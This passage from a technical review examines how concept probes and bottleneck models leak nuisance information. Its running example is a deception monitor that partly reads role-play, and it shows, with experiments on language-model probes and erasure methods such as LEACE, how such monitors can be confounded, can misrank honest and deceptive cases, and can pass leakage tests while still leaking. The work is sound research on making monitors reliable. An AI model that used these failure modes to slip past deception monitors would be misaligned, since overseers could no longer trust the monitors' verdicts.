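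| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The strong penalty reduced the ratio from 28.1% to 0.0% on MPI3D but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, where the reported margins of error are 0.7 and 0.5 points. Standard concept bottleneck models also kept information useless for the task. Their ratio for the unrelated nuisances was 7.4% on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D, and even the weak penalty reduced both to 0.0%.

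The penalty barely affected how well the components predicted their own concepts. Concept accuracy was 100% for all models on the two synthetic data sets. With the strong penalty, it stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell by half a percentage point on CUB and AwA2, to 95.8% and 97.6%.

Task accuracy on MPI3D, however, fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this is not a defect, because the concepts don't determine the object's shape and a model that has only the concepts must often guess. Two other variants support this interpretation. They pass only a yes-or-no version of each concept to the task head, and their task accuracy was 24.2%. Their components still had ratios of 28.2% and 24.3%, so the nuisance was present but of little use to the task head.

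Correcting concepts by hand gave further evidence of leakage. In a standard model, an operator corrects a yes-or-no concept by setting its component to the 5th or 95th percentile of that component's values. This also overwrites any other information the component carries, and correcting several concepts at once sometimes increased the model's errors. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, where all models had low ratios, corrections worked about equally well for every method.

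### Why the penalty failed on CIFAR-10

Almudévar and colleagues suggest that removing nuisances completely from highly varied data may require a more capable encoder. Their CIFAR-10 encoder had only two convolutional layers, while their MPI3D encoder was a 20-layer network.

The "strong" setting also used a smaller penalty weight γ on CIFAR-10 (0.5) and on CUB and AwA2 (0.3) than on the synthetic data sets (5). These weights are not directly comparable because the other parts of the training objective differ between data sets, but the experiments don't show what a weight of 5 would have done on CIFAR-10.

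The encoder's errors in detecting concepts are a third explanation. A component can have the same value for every image with a given concept label only if the encoder can identify that label. The encoder always did so on the synthetic images, but it was wrong about 15% of the time on CIFAR-10, and its errors probably depend on other visible properties of the image. For example, if it tends to miss an attribute in dark images, the component carries information about darkness even when the true label is known. Some of the remaining 17.6% may therefore come from these errors, which a stronger penalty would not correct.

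The low ratios on CUB and AwA2 do not necessarily mean that little information leaked. Leakage cannot exceed H(N|C), but the ratio divides it by H(N), so the ratio's maximum is below 100% whenever the concepts help to predict the nuisance. In the earlier example with role-play and deception, a score that revealed role-play completely would have a ratio of 46.9% at 90% agreement and 8.1% at 99%. Many attributes of birds and animals occur together, so the leakage on CUB could be more than 3.8% of the maximum possible.

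### Why a ratio of zero does not certify absence

Like Pimentel and colleagues' gain, the ratio subtracts one estimated entropy from another, so it can be higher or lower than the true value. Suppose H(N|C) is 0.469 bits and H(N|C,Z) is 0.419 bits, so the leakage is 0.05 bits. If the first network's estimate of H(N|C) is 0.01 bits too high and the second network's estimate of H(N|C,Z) is 0.07 bits too high, the measured leakage is −0.01 bits. If the errors are swapped, it is 0.11 bits.

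For a single probe with one yes-or-no target and one yes-or-no nuisance, an evaluator can avoid one of these errors by computing H(N|C) from counts of the four label combinations instead of estimating it with a network. The leakage estimate is then a lower bound, apart from sampling error, so the evaluator can use it to prove that a score leaks but not to rule out leakage.

Averaging can also hide leakage. If one of the 79 nuisances on CIFAR-10 had a ratio of 50% and the others had a ratio of 0%, the reported average would be 0.6%.

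The ratio also covers only labelled nuisances, so it can miss other information that the components carry, as it did on Shapes3D. With the weak penalty, the average ratio for floor and wall colour was only 2.5%, but the model identified the object's shape in 100% of images. With the strong penalty it did so in 30.1%, close to the 29.7% of the variants that use yes-or-no concepts. The components of the weakly penalised model must therefore have carried the missing information about shape. The ratio was low despite this because shape was the task label and not one of the nuisances.

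### Metrics that do not need nuisance labels

In practice, the nuisances are often unlabelled. Almudévar and colleagues propose choosing γ with metrics that need only the components and the concept labels:

- Centered kernel alignment measures how similar the components are to the concept labels overall.
- Disentanglement measures whether each component captures at most one concept.
- The Oracle Impurity Score compares how well each component predicts every concept with how well the true concepts predict one another. It is zero when the two patterns match.

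They ranked their models by each metric and by the ratio for task-related nuisances, then calculated how strongly each metric's ranking correlated with the ratio's. Across the five data sets, the strength of the correlation was 0.71 to 0.95 for kernel alignment, 0.66 to 0.90 for the Oracle Impurity Score and 0.43 to 0.99 for disentanglement. They conclude that kernel alignment and the Oracle Impurity Score are good substitutes for the ratio. But they compared few models, and three of them are the same method with different penalties. A strong correlation is less surprising when one adjustable penalty affects both the metric and the ratio.

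The metrics also lose most of their value for a single probe. With one concept, the Oracle Impurity Score is just twice the difference between 1 and the probe's AUROC. The scores C and C + 0.4N both have an AUROC of 1, so both get a perfect impurity score of 0. The metric can detect role-play in the score only if role-play is one of the listed concepts, which again requires role-play labels.

Kernel alignment has the opposite weakness. For one score and one yes-or-no label, its linear version is the squared correlation between them. In the earlier example with a noisy reading of deception and an exact reading of role-play, the squared correlation is 0.50 for the target-only probe, 0.64 for the nuisance-only probe and 0.74 for the bound-minimising probe. The target-only probe is the only one without leakage, yet it scores worst, as it does under the bound. With the class means fixed at 1 and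 −1, the squared correlation is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance within each class, so it ranks probes exactly as the bound does.

### Penalising the total instead of the surplus

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*) penalise the total information that the predicted concepts contain about the image, written here as I(Z;X). This total includes information about the target as well as the surplus. Their objective separately rewards components for information about the concepts and the task label.

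The experiments applied two versions of the penalty, one using a bound made up of cross-entropies and the other estimating I(Z;X) directly, to six kinds of concept bottleneck model. On CUB, for a model that learns its graded concepts and the task together, both versions reduced the Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69% to about 2.0%. Concept accuracy rose slightly, from 95.6% to about 96%, and task accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%. For a model whose yes-or-no concepts are trained separately from the task, the impurity score fell only slightly, from 3.77% to between 3.58% and 3.69%.

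However, for the same jointly trained model, I(Z;X) was higher with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the unpenalised model had compressed too much and lost useful features, while the penalised model kept what was relevant to the task. Their measurements do not establish this, because I(Z;X) can rise when Z holds more information about the concepts or when the surplus grows. Task-relevant information also need not be about the concepts. On MPI3D, the standard model's extra task accuracy came from information outside the concepts, which Almudévar and colleagues counted as leakage.

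The strength of the penalty also made little difference. Six settings between 0.1 and 0.9 changed task accuracy on CUB by at most half a percentage point, and Galliamov and colleagues call these results inconclusive. Unlike the originals, the penalised models also add random noise to their concept predictions, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this noise from that of the penalty.

The results for two other data sets, AwA2 and aPY, are less reliable. For two of the model types, all the unpenalised leakage figures on AwA2 are identical to those on CUB, including the margins of error. The average leakage scores on aPY, a data set of 32 everyday classes, are also all within 0.1 of the corresponding scores on AwA2. Such close agreement between different data sets suggests a mistake in the reported figures.

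### Two information-theoretic leakage scores

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define leakage as I(Y;Z|C), the information that the components Z carry about the task label Y beyond the true concepts C. To estimate it, they train two classifiers and subtract one cross-entropy from the other, as with the Uncertainty Reduction Ratio. A good estimate would have revealed the information about shape that the weakly penalised Shapes3D model kept, because shape was its task label.

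Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic vectors with 500 or 2,500 features. Some features determined the concepts, and others entered the components only as leakage. The task label depended on both the concepts and the leaked features. They varied the number of features that determined the concepts over 30 levels, with 50 or 200 concepts and 500 to 10,000 examples, and averaged five runs for each setting. As more features determined the concepts and fewer were left to leak, the leakage estimate fell in nearly all configurations. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most consistent results of the three classifiers they compared.

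This is evidence that the measure responds to leakage in the right direction. But the test did not compare the estimates with the true values, so it doesn't show how accurate they are. A few estimates were negative, which Makonnen and colleagues attribute to noise and the limits of their implementation. Such errors can also produce an estimate of zero when some leakage is present.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate scores for two kinds of leakage. One is the extra information that a learned concept has about the task label, compared with the true concept. The other is the extra information that it has about the other concepts. For a deception probe with role-play as the other concept, the second comparison would be I(Z;N) − I(C;N). Applying the chain rule in both orders gives

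I(Z;N) − I(C;N) = I(Z;N|C) − I(C;N|Z).

The first term on the right is the leakage. The second is the information the true label would add about role-play once the score is known, and it can be positive when the score is an imperfect copy of the label. Imprecision in the score can therefore cancel out leakage in the difference. Suppose that, on the test set where role-play and deception agree in 90% of transcripts, a detector reports role-play but reverses its answer at random 10% of the time. I(Z;N) and I(C;N) are then both 0.531 bits, so the difference is zero, even though the detector reads only role-play and has 0.211 bits of leakage. A positive difference would prove leakage if I(Z;N) and I(C;N) were known exactly, but a difference of zero can occur with or without leakage.

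Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" differently, to mean decisions that relevant information doesn't support. Their score measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a classification. It depends on how the task head uses the components, so a low score wouldn't show that each component contains only its own concept.

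### What carries over to a frozen language model

Almudévar and colleagues trained the encoder together with the components, so the encoder could learn to read a concept more precisely and discard other properties. A probe's designer has to use the activations the language model already computes, which limits what the penalty can achieve.

With a strong penalty, a linear bottleneck probe is close to Fisher's linear discriminant and has the same weakness on confounded data. This weakness is smaller when the activation encodes the target more precisely.

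An encoder that can change during training may learn such a reading, but a linear probe on frozen activations can only combine readings already there. A nonlinear probe may extract a more precise reading, but may also find nuisances that a linear probe would miss.

Galliamov and colleagues come closest to testing this limitation, although they used images. On CUB they trained the encoder, while on AwA2 and aPY they used fixed image vectors and trained only the layers on top. For the jointly trained model, the Oracle Impurity Score fell by 57% on CUB and by about 13% on both AwA2 and aPY. One would expect a smaller improvement with a frozen encoder, but the data sets also differ in other ways, and the leakage figures for AwA2 and aPY are doubtful.

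For language models, compressing frozen vectors with an information bottleneck goes back at least to Li and Eisner's *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (2019). They compressed pretrained word vectors into tags or shorter vectors, keeping what helped a parser analyse sentences. They wanted a more accurate parser, so any information that improved parsing was worth keeping. A deception monitor trained this way would also keep information about role-play if it helped predict the labels.

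The measurements are easier to apply to probes than the training method is. For a probe's score and a deception label, the Uncertainty Reduction Ratio for role-play is the result of the earlier leakage test, which swaps target and nuisance, divided by H(N).

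## Experiments that vary a nuisance while the target stays fixed

The measures described so far are calculated from a fixed set of texts or images, so they can't show how a probe's score would change if one property of a text changed and everything else stayed the same. Klein tested this by editing texts, and found that probes with almost the same AUROC could differ several-fold in how much a nuisance edit changed their scores. Removing the nuisance from the activations before training made probes less sensitive to it, but some sensitivity usually remained.

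### Four pairs of target and nuisance

Klein used three collections of English text and four pairs of properties:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edited pairs | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Sentiment about the service | Sentiment about the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation ("not", "never") | 1,427 | 58% |
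| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person ("I", "my") | 1,083 | 68% |

The probes read activations from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven layers each, averaged over the tokens of a text. For each model and pair of properties, Klein trained 70 standard probes, which use no nuisance labels. They include difference-in-means probes, logistic regressions with penalties of different strengths, and partial least squares, a regression method that first compresses the activation into a few directions. Another 35 used nuisance labels to remove the nuisance from the activations first. Each training set had 2,000 texts, and target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. At 50% they are unrelated, and 90% is the rate in the earlier role-play example.

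A counterfactual edit is a change to the input text meant to alter one property and leave the others unchanged. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews, changing what a review says about the food. For the biographies, a language model swapped the subject's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For the Amazon reviews, the model replaced short phrases, such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should change neither target nor nuisance. They show how much a score moves when only the wording changes.

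Klein gave two language models both versions of each text in random order, without telling them which was the original or which property was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target was the same, the nuisance had changed, the text was still fluent and its meaning had not changed in any other major way. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance instead, and both models also had to judge the opinion equally strong in the two versions.

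### Within-class leakage, conflict and counterfactual shift

Klein measured dependence on the nuisance in several ways:

- **Within-class leakage** is how well the score predicts the nuisance when the target is held fixed. It is the distance from 0.5 of the score's AUROC for the nuisance, averaged over the two target classes. Its maximum is 0.5.
- **Conflict AUROC** is the AUROC for the target on only those texts where target and nuisance disagree. A probe that relies on the nuisance ranks these texts badly.
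- **Counterfactual shift** is the average change in the score when an edit flips the nuisance, divided by the gap between the two target classes' average scores. The gap comes from texts in which target and nuisance are unrelated. A shift of 1 means that the nuisance edit moves the score as far as a change of target class would. The sign is positive if the score moves towards the class that the nuisance accompanied in training.

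The earlier example, in which an activation contains a noisy reading of deception and an exact reading of role-play, shows how the measures behave. These are calculated values for the three probes compared there:

| Probe | AUROC at 90% agreement | Within-class leakage | Conflict AUROC | Counterfactual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Bound-minimising | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 2.22 |
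| Nuisance only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | Undefined |

The bound-minimising probe has the best ordinary AUROC, but adding role-play to a transcript moves its score by more than twice the score gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. Its conflict AUROC of 0.04 means it nearly always scores honest role-play higher than a lie told without role-play. Counterfactual shift is undefined for the nuisance-only probe because the shift is divided by the gap between the two class averages, which is zero when target and nuisance are unrelated.

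Within-class leakage and conflict AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so they may not reflect the size of an effect. The earlier scores C + 0.4N and C + 0.0001N both have the maximum within-class leakage of 0.5 and a perfect conflict AUROC of 1, but their counterfactual shifts are 0.4 and 0.0001. Klein also warns that a high conflict AUROC doesn't validate a probe, because the score −N ranks the conflicting texts perfectly. The counterfactual shift can understate an effect because positive and negative changes can cancel, so Klein also reports the average absolute change.

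### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

The table below covers standard probes trained at 90% agreement. A probe is equivalent if its AUROC passes the earlier test for being within 0.01 of the best probe's.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Their counterfactual shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
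| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For some Qwen probes, rewriting the comments about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Among all Qwen service probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 on conflict reviews, which praise the food and criticise the service, or the reverse. Some probes therefore did worse than chance on these reviews.

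Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap, so rewording alone doesn't explain the larger shifts. This comparison is weaker for the restaurant reviews, where the crowd workers' edits changed more of the text than the placebo edits did. For the biographies, equivalence was easy to achieve because nearly every probe was close to a perfect AUROC, which left little room for the test set to show differences between them.

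Higher AUROC did not reliably mean lower sensitivity either. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and counterfactual shift ranged from −0.61 on restaurant reviews, where probes with higher AUROC tended to be less sensitive, to +0.38 on biographies, where they tended to be more sensitive. Both results are from Gemma. Klein treats the correlations as descriptive because many of these probes are variants of one another.

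Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't help determine whether it also responds to a nuisance. Across both models and the training sets, every service probe within 0.01 of the best shifted by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap when the service sentiment was edited, but the same probes' shifts in response to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

### Correlated training data and overlapping directions

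Most of the systematic sensitivity came from the training data. When target and nuisance were unrelated in training, the most accurate probes had counterfactual shifts within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and Amazon reviews.

Comparing the two Amazon nuisances helps separate the effect of correlations in the training data from the effect of correlations normally found in reviews. Negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet at 90% agreement, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If probes relied on whatever usually accompanies negative sentiment, negation should have had the larger effect. A nuisance with no natural connection to the target can therefore affect a probe if the training set links them.

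Balanced training was less effective on restaurant reviews. The most accurate Qwen probes still had average shifts of 0.02 to 0.28, and some individual reviews changed more than these averages. Among the reasonably accurate probes, the median absolute change was 0.25, compared with a signed shift of 0.07 and a placebo change of 0.06.

Klein gives a geometric explanation, and a short calculation makes it precise. Suppose an activation is Cu + Nv plus random noise, where the target C and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, and u and v are unit vectors with cosine c between them. Let ρ be the rate at which C and N agree in training, and let r = 2ρ − 1.

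1. The difference between the class means is u + rv, so this is the direction of a difference-in-means probe.
2. Changing N from 0 to 1 adds v to the activation and moves the score by (u + rv)·v = c + r.
3. On balanced data, the class gap is (u + rv)·u = 1 + rc.
4. The counterfactual shift is therefore (c + r)/(1 + rc).

If the two directions are at right angles, c is 0 and the shift at 90% agreement is 0.8. Klein measured about 0.75 for every kind of standard probe in a simulation of this type. If the training data are balanced, r is 0 and the shift equals c, so a probe can respond to the nuisance because the model represents the two properties along similar directions. In the same simulation, increasing the overlap raised the shift by 0.83 to 0.87 while the AUROC of standard probes changed by at most 0.03.

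In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83. This geometry predicted how sensitive difference-in-means probes were to food, with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression probes reflected much less of the overlap. Klein links this difference to how well these activations encode the target.

### Why a probe uses a nuisance it does not need

Training a probe for accuracy encourages it to use any nuisance that helps it classify. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can use a nuisance even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. Their proof assumes conditions that favour a probe that reads only the target. The target and nuisance occupy separate coordinates of the activation, and the target's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training example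 correctly.

Their proof concerns the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same boundary, under mild conditions, if the classes are separable and training continues indefinitely. The best probe that uses only the target's coordinates has some examples nearest to its boundary. If the nuisance coordinates could classify those examples correctly, the maximum-margin probe gives the nuisance some weight. This is because a little weight on the nuisance moves those examples away from the boundary. It may bring other examples closer, but they started further away.

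A small constructed data set shows how large this effect can be:

| Examples | Target coordinate | Nuisance coordinate | Distance, target only | Distance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard lies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Hard honest answers | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Easy lies | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Easy honest answers | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Weights of 1/√2 on each coordinate put every example 1.41 from the boundary, the largest margin possible for a linear boundary. The maximum-margin probe therefore relies on the nuisance as much as on the target, although the target alone would classify every example correctly. The number of examples of each kind doesn't affect the probe, even if 99% of them are easy examples, in which the nuisance points the wrong way.

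Balancing a data set as a whole therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe reads only its target, because the hardest examples may still be unbalanced. Klein's results after balanced training suggest that this problem was minor for biographies and Amazon reviews. The theorem guarantees only that the weight isn't zero, which is no reason to expect a large effect in every data set.

Kumar and colleagues mainly test what happens when researchers use such probes to remove a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. If the probe also relies on features of another task, INLP deletes those too. To test this, Kumar and colleagues first trained classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it should have left their accuracy unchanged.

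Instead, accuracy fell. For a classifier that detects whether one sentence contradicts another, removing negation eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. In a synthetic data set where the task was to detect number words and the unwanted concept was sentence length, stopping the removal when accuracy first dropped didn't help. When the two concepts agreed 80% of the time, editing the length then changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

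These results also weaken the evidence from removal experiments such as Elazar and colleagues', which used INLP. A model may perform worse after such a removal only because INLP deleted something other than the target concept.

Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, |1 − A/A*|, that measures a classifier's reliance on a nuisance without editing texts. For a probe, A is its accuracy on texts whose combination of target and nuisance is rare in training. A* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same texts, after training on data in which the nuisance never varies. If the probe gets 60% of these texts right and the clean probe gets 80%, the score is 0.25. In the synthetic data set, the probes that INLP trained for sentence length soon scored close to 1. Like conflict AUROC, however, the spuriousness score misses the leakage in C + 0.4N, because C + 0.4N makes no errors at a suitable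 threshold.

### Choosing among accurate probes

Researchers usually select the layer and settings with the highest AUROC on development data. Klein compared this with selecting those with the highest conflict AUROC, which requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. For Qwen at 90% agreement, selecting by conflict AUROC lowered the average counterfactual shift from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews, from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies and from 0.17 to 0.11 for the first person. It made no difference for negation, where the usual choice already had a shift of only 0.04. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 across both models.

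Another rule, choosing the probe with the least within-class leakage among those within 0.01 of the best AUROC, was less consistent. It did better than conflict AUROC on biographies but raised the shift for negation from 0.04 to 0.07. One possible reason is that within-class leakage also counts natural differences between texts with and without the nuisance that an edit may not reproduce. For example, negative reviews that contain "not" could be milder than those that don't.

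### How far the edits can be trusted

Counterfactual shift measures dependence on the nuisance only if the edits leave the target unchanged. The two judges check this imperfectly. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. They disagreed mostly because the Qwen judge was much stricter.

By the human labels for the restaurant reviews, 94% of the edits that both judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits judged. But the judges also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may be unrepresentative. The most accurate service probes shifted by 0.41 to 1.15 across the two models without filtering, compared with 0.26 to 0.89 on accepted edits. The size of the shifts therefore depends on the filter, although Klein's ranking of the probes hardly changed.

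Klein also planted errors in edits that the judges had already accepted. Both judges passed at most 10% of reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled texts, but up to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion and 18% of biographies with mixed gender cues. They passed 52% to 88% of changes to minor facts, which the rule is meant to allow.

The negation edits are the least convincing. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted edits, and one rated 12% and the other 22% as broken or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. Probe scores also moved by about the same absolute amount, 0.07 to 0.09 of the class gap, whether or not the training data linked negation with sentiment. Replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a review harsher, so even a perfect sentiment probe should respond to it.

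Some nuisances are hard to edit. Klein used a set of online comments in which the target was toxicity and the nuisance was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. Klein replaced the group's name with another, but both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Changing the group often changes the claim. For example, if a comment says a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight changes the accusation.

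The study tested linear probes on two models of modest size. Probes that read the last token instead of the average over tokens showed the same pattern, with a wider range of shifts on biographies (0.10 to 0.74).

### Four measures for a subspace

A probe's score uses one direction, but researchers also make claims about subspaces, such as "these 28 directions represent profession". Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, evaluate such claims by training linear classifiers inside and outside the subspace:

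- **Retention** is the accuracy of predicting the target from the subspace.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy of predicting the target from what remains after removing the subspace.
- **Purity** is the error rate when predicting another concept from the subspace, so a higher value is better.
- **Interference** is the error rate when predicting that other concept after removing the subspace.

Their "leakage" is information about the target outside the subspace, not nuisance leakage. A probe can still read only its target when such information exists. Purity is the measure closest to exclusivity.

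Naowarat and colleagues compared several ways of finding a subspace. Logistic regression uses the directions of its learned weights. LEACE is a method for erasing a concept, and the directions that it would delete form its subspace. They estimated subspaces on one part of a collection of biographies, trained the classifiers on another and tested them on a third. These are results for BERT activations, in per cent:

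| Subspace | Method | Retention | Purity | Leakage (target outside) | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 70.0 | 98.7 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Best case | 99.1 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 13.5 | 63.8 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Best case | 74.7 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 |

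The two methods found different gender subspaces that predicted gender equally well. A classifier could still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy after the logistic-regression subspace was removed. A result about one subspace for a concept therefore may not hold for another.

For profession, neither subspace was pure. A classifier could predict gender with 86.5% accuracy from the logistic-regression subspace and 73.4% from the LEACE subspace, compared with 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Some of this extra accuracy is legitimate, because even a perfect copy of the profession label would help to predict gender. A subspace that retains profession therefore cannot reach the best case of 46.5% error, and a fair test would hold profession fixed.

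Purity can also look better than it is. The gender subspaces have a perfect purity of 70.0%, which is the error rate from always guessing the most common profession. Knowing someone's gender changes the probabilities of surgeon and nurse, but it may not change which of the 28 professions is the best single guess, in which case the error rate stays the same.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which changes activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance, while ensuring that no linear predictor can extract the erased concept. If the nuisance is role-play, activations with and without it must have the same average after erasure.

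If every group has the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under the usual training losses, because those losses are convex. Convexity means that replacing each activation with its group's average can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. When the averages are equal, the predictor gives the same output for every text after this replacement. If the averages differ, some linear predictor beats a constant guess.

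LEACE equalises the averages in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations between directions.
2. Delete the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the nuisance. For a yes-or-no nuisance, there is at most one.
3. Reverse the rescaling.

The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser. Naowarat and colleagues could still predict gender with 58.6% accuracy on new biographies. The gap was larger when they erased speaker identity from HuBERT, a speech model. After they fitted LEACE to 40 speakers, a classifier could still identify 40 other speakers with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for guessing. Fitting and testing on the same speakers reduced accuracy to 2.7%. When they fitted LEACE to 1,172 speakers and erased the same number of directions as before, accuracy was still 39.7%. Erasing 500 directions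 reduced it to 6.9%, but those directions also contained much of the information about speech sounds.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' activations for photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same new data.

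Methods for nonlinear erasure exist, but how well they appear to work depends on which classifiers are used to test them. For example, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports one configuration in which neural networks were at chance but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, recovered the erased attribute with about 80% accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports better results. After gender was erased from biographies, three kinds of nonlinear classifier were only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points above the 53.7% accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, though another classifier could still do better. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

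A linear monitor can't exploit nonlinear information by itself, but its decisions can still depend on the nuisance, because LEACE equalises a linear score's average across groups but not the rest of its distribution. In the earlier example, honest role-play transcripts all score 0, and the other honest transcripts score −1 or 1 equally often. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 flags half of the honest transcripts without role-play and none of those with it.

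### Erasing the nuisance within each class

Erasure has a more basic problem when target and nuisance are correlated. In the role-play example, the activation is (C + e, N), where C is the deception label and N is role-play. Both are −1 or 1, and they agree in 90% of transcripts. LEACE turns the activation into (C + e − 0.8N, 0). The remaining coordinate is uncorrelated with role-play over the whole data set, as required. But adding role-play while holding the deception label fixed lowers the score, with a counterfactual shift of −0.8. The AUROC for deception at 90% agreement also falls to 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the target-only probe.

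He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. The covariance between a score Z and a nuisance N has two parts:

Cov(Z,N) = average within-class covariance + covariance between the class averages.

If the score separates the target classes and the nuisance is more common in one of them, the second part isn't zero. The total can then be zero only if the within-class part cancels it, so the score must depend on the nuisance when the target is fixed. In the example, the two parts are −0.288 and 0.288.

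The solution is to erase only the differences the nuisance makes within each target class. In the example, once the deception label is fixed, role-play varies only with the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves C + e, the target-only probe.

He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that does this and tested it on hospital chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Ordinary LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while the within-class version reduced it only to 0.865. Nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube after either method. With the diagnosis held fixed, the best classifier's AUROC for the tube fell from 0.870 to 0.771 with ordinary LEACE and 0.767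 with the within-class version.

A result in *LEACE* is consistent with this problem. A classifier predicted profession from BERT activations, and its rate of correct predictions for a given profession differed between men and women by 0.198 (root mean square across professions). Erasing gender from the activations lowered this gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158. A linear classifier could therefore still treat men and women in the same profession differently after the erasure.

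Klein's nuisance-erased probes remove the average within-class difference before fitting a logistic regression. The table compares their counterfactual shifts with those of ordinary logistic regression at 90% agreement, with settings chosen by AUROC:

| Target and nuisance | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, erased | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
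| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The erased and ordinary probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC except on restaurant reviews, where the estimates were too imprecise to establish equivalence. Erasure removed about two-thirds of the biography probes' sensitivity to gender with almost no loss in AUROC.

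One likely reason is that few examples are informative. In a training set of 2,000 texts with 90% agreement, only about 100 in each target class have the less common nuisance value. This makes the estimate of the within-class difference noisy, and the part it misses stays in the activations. He and colleagues had a similar problem with X-rays that showed a tube but no collapsed lung. When they fitted the within-class eraser to the same images they tested it on, a linear classifier could no longer detect the tube within either diagnosis group.

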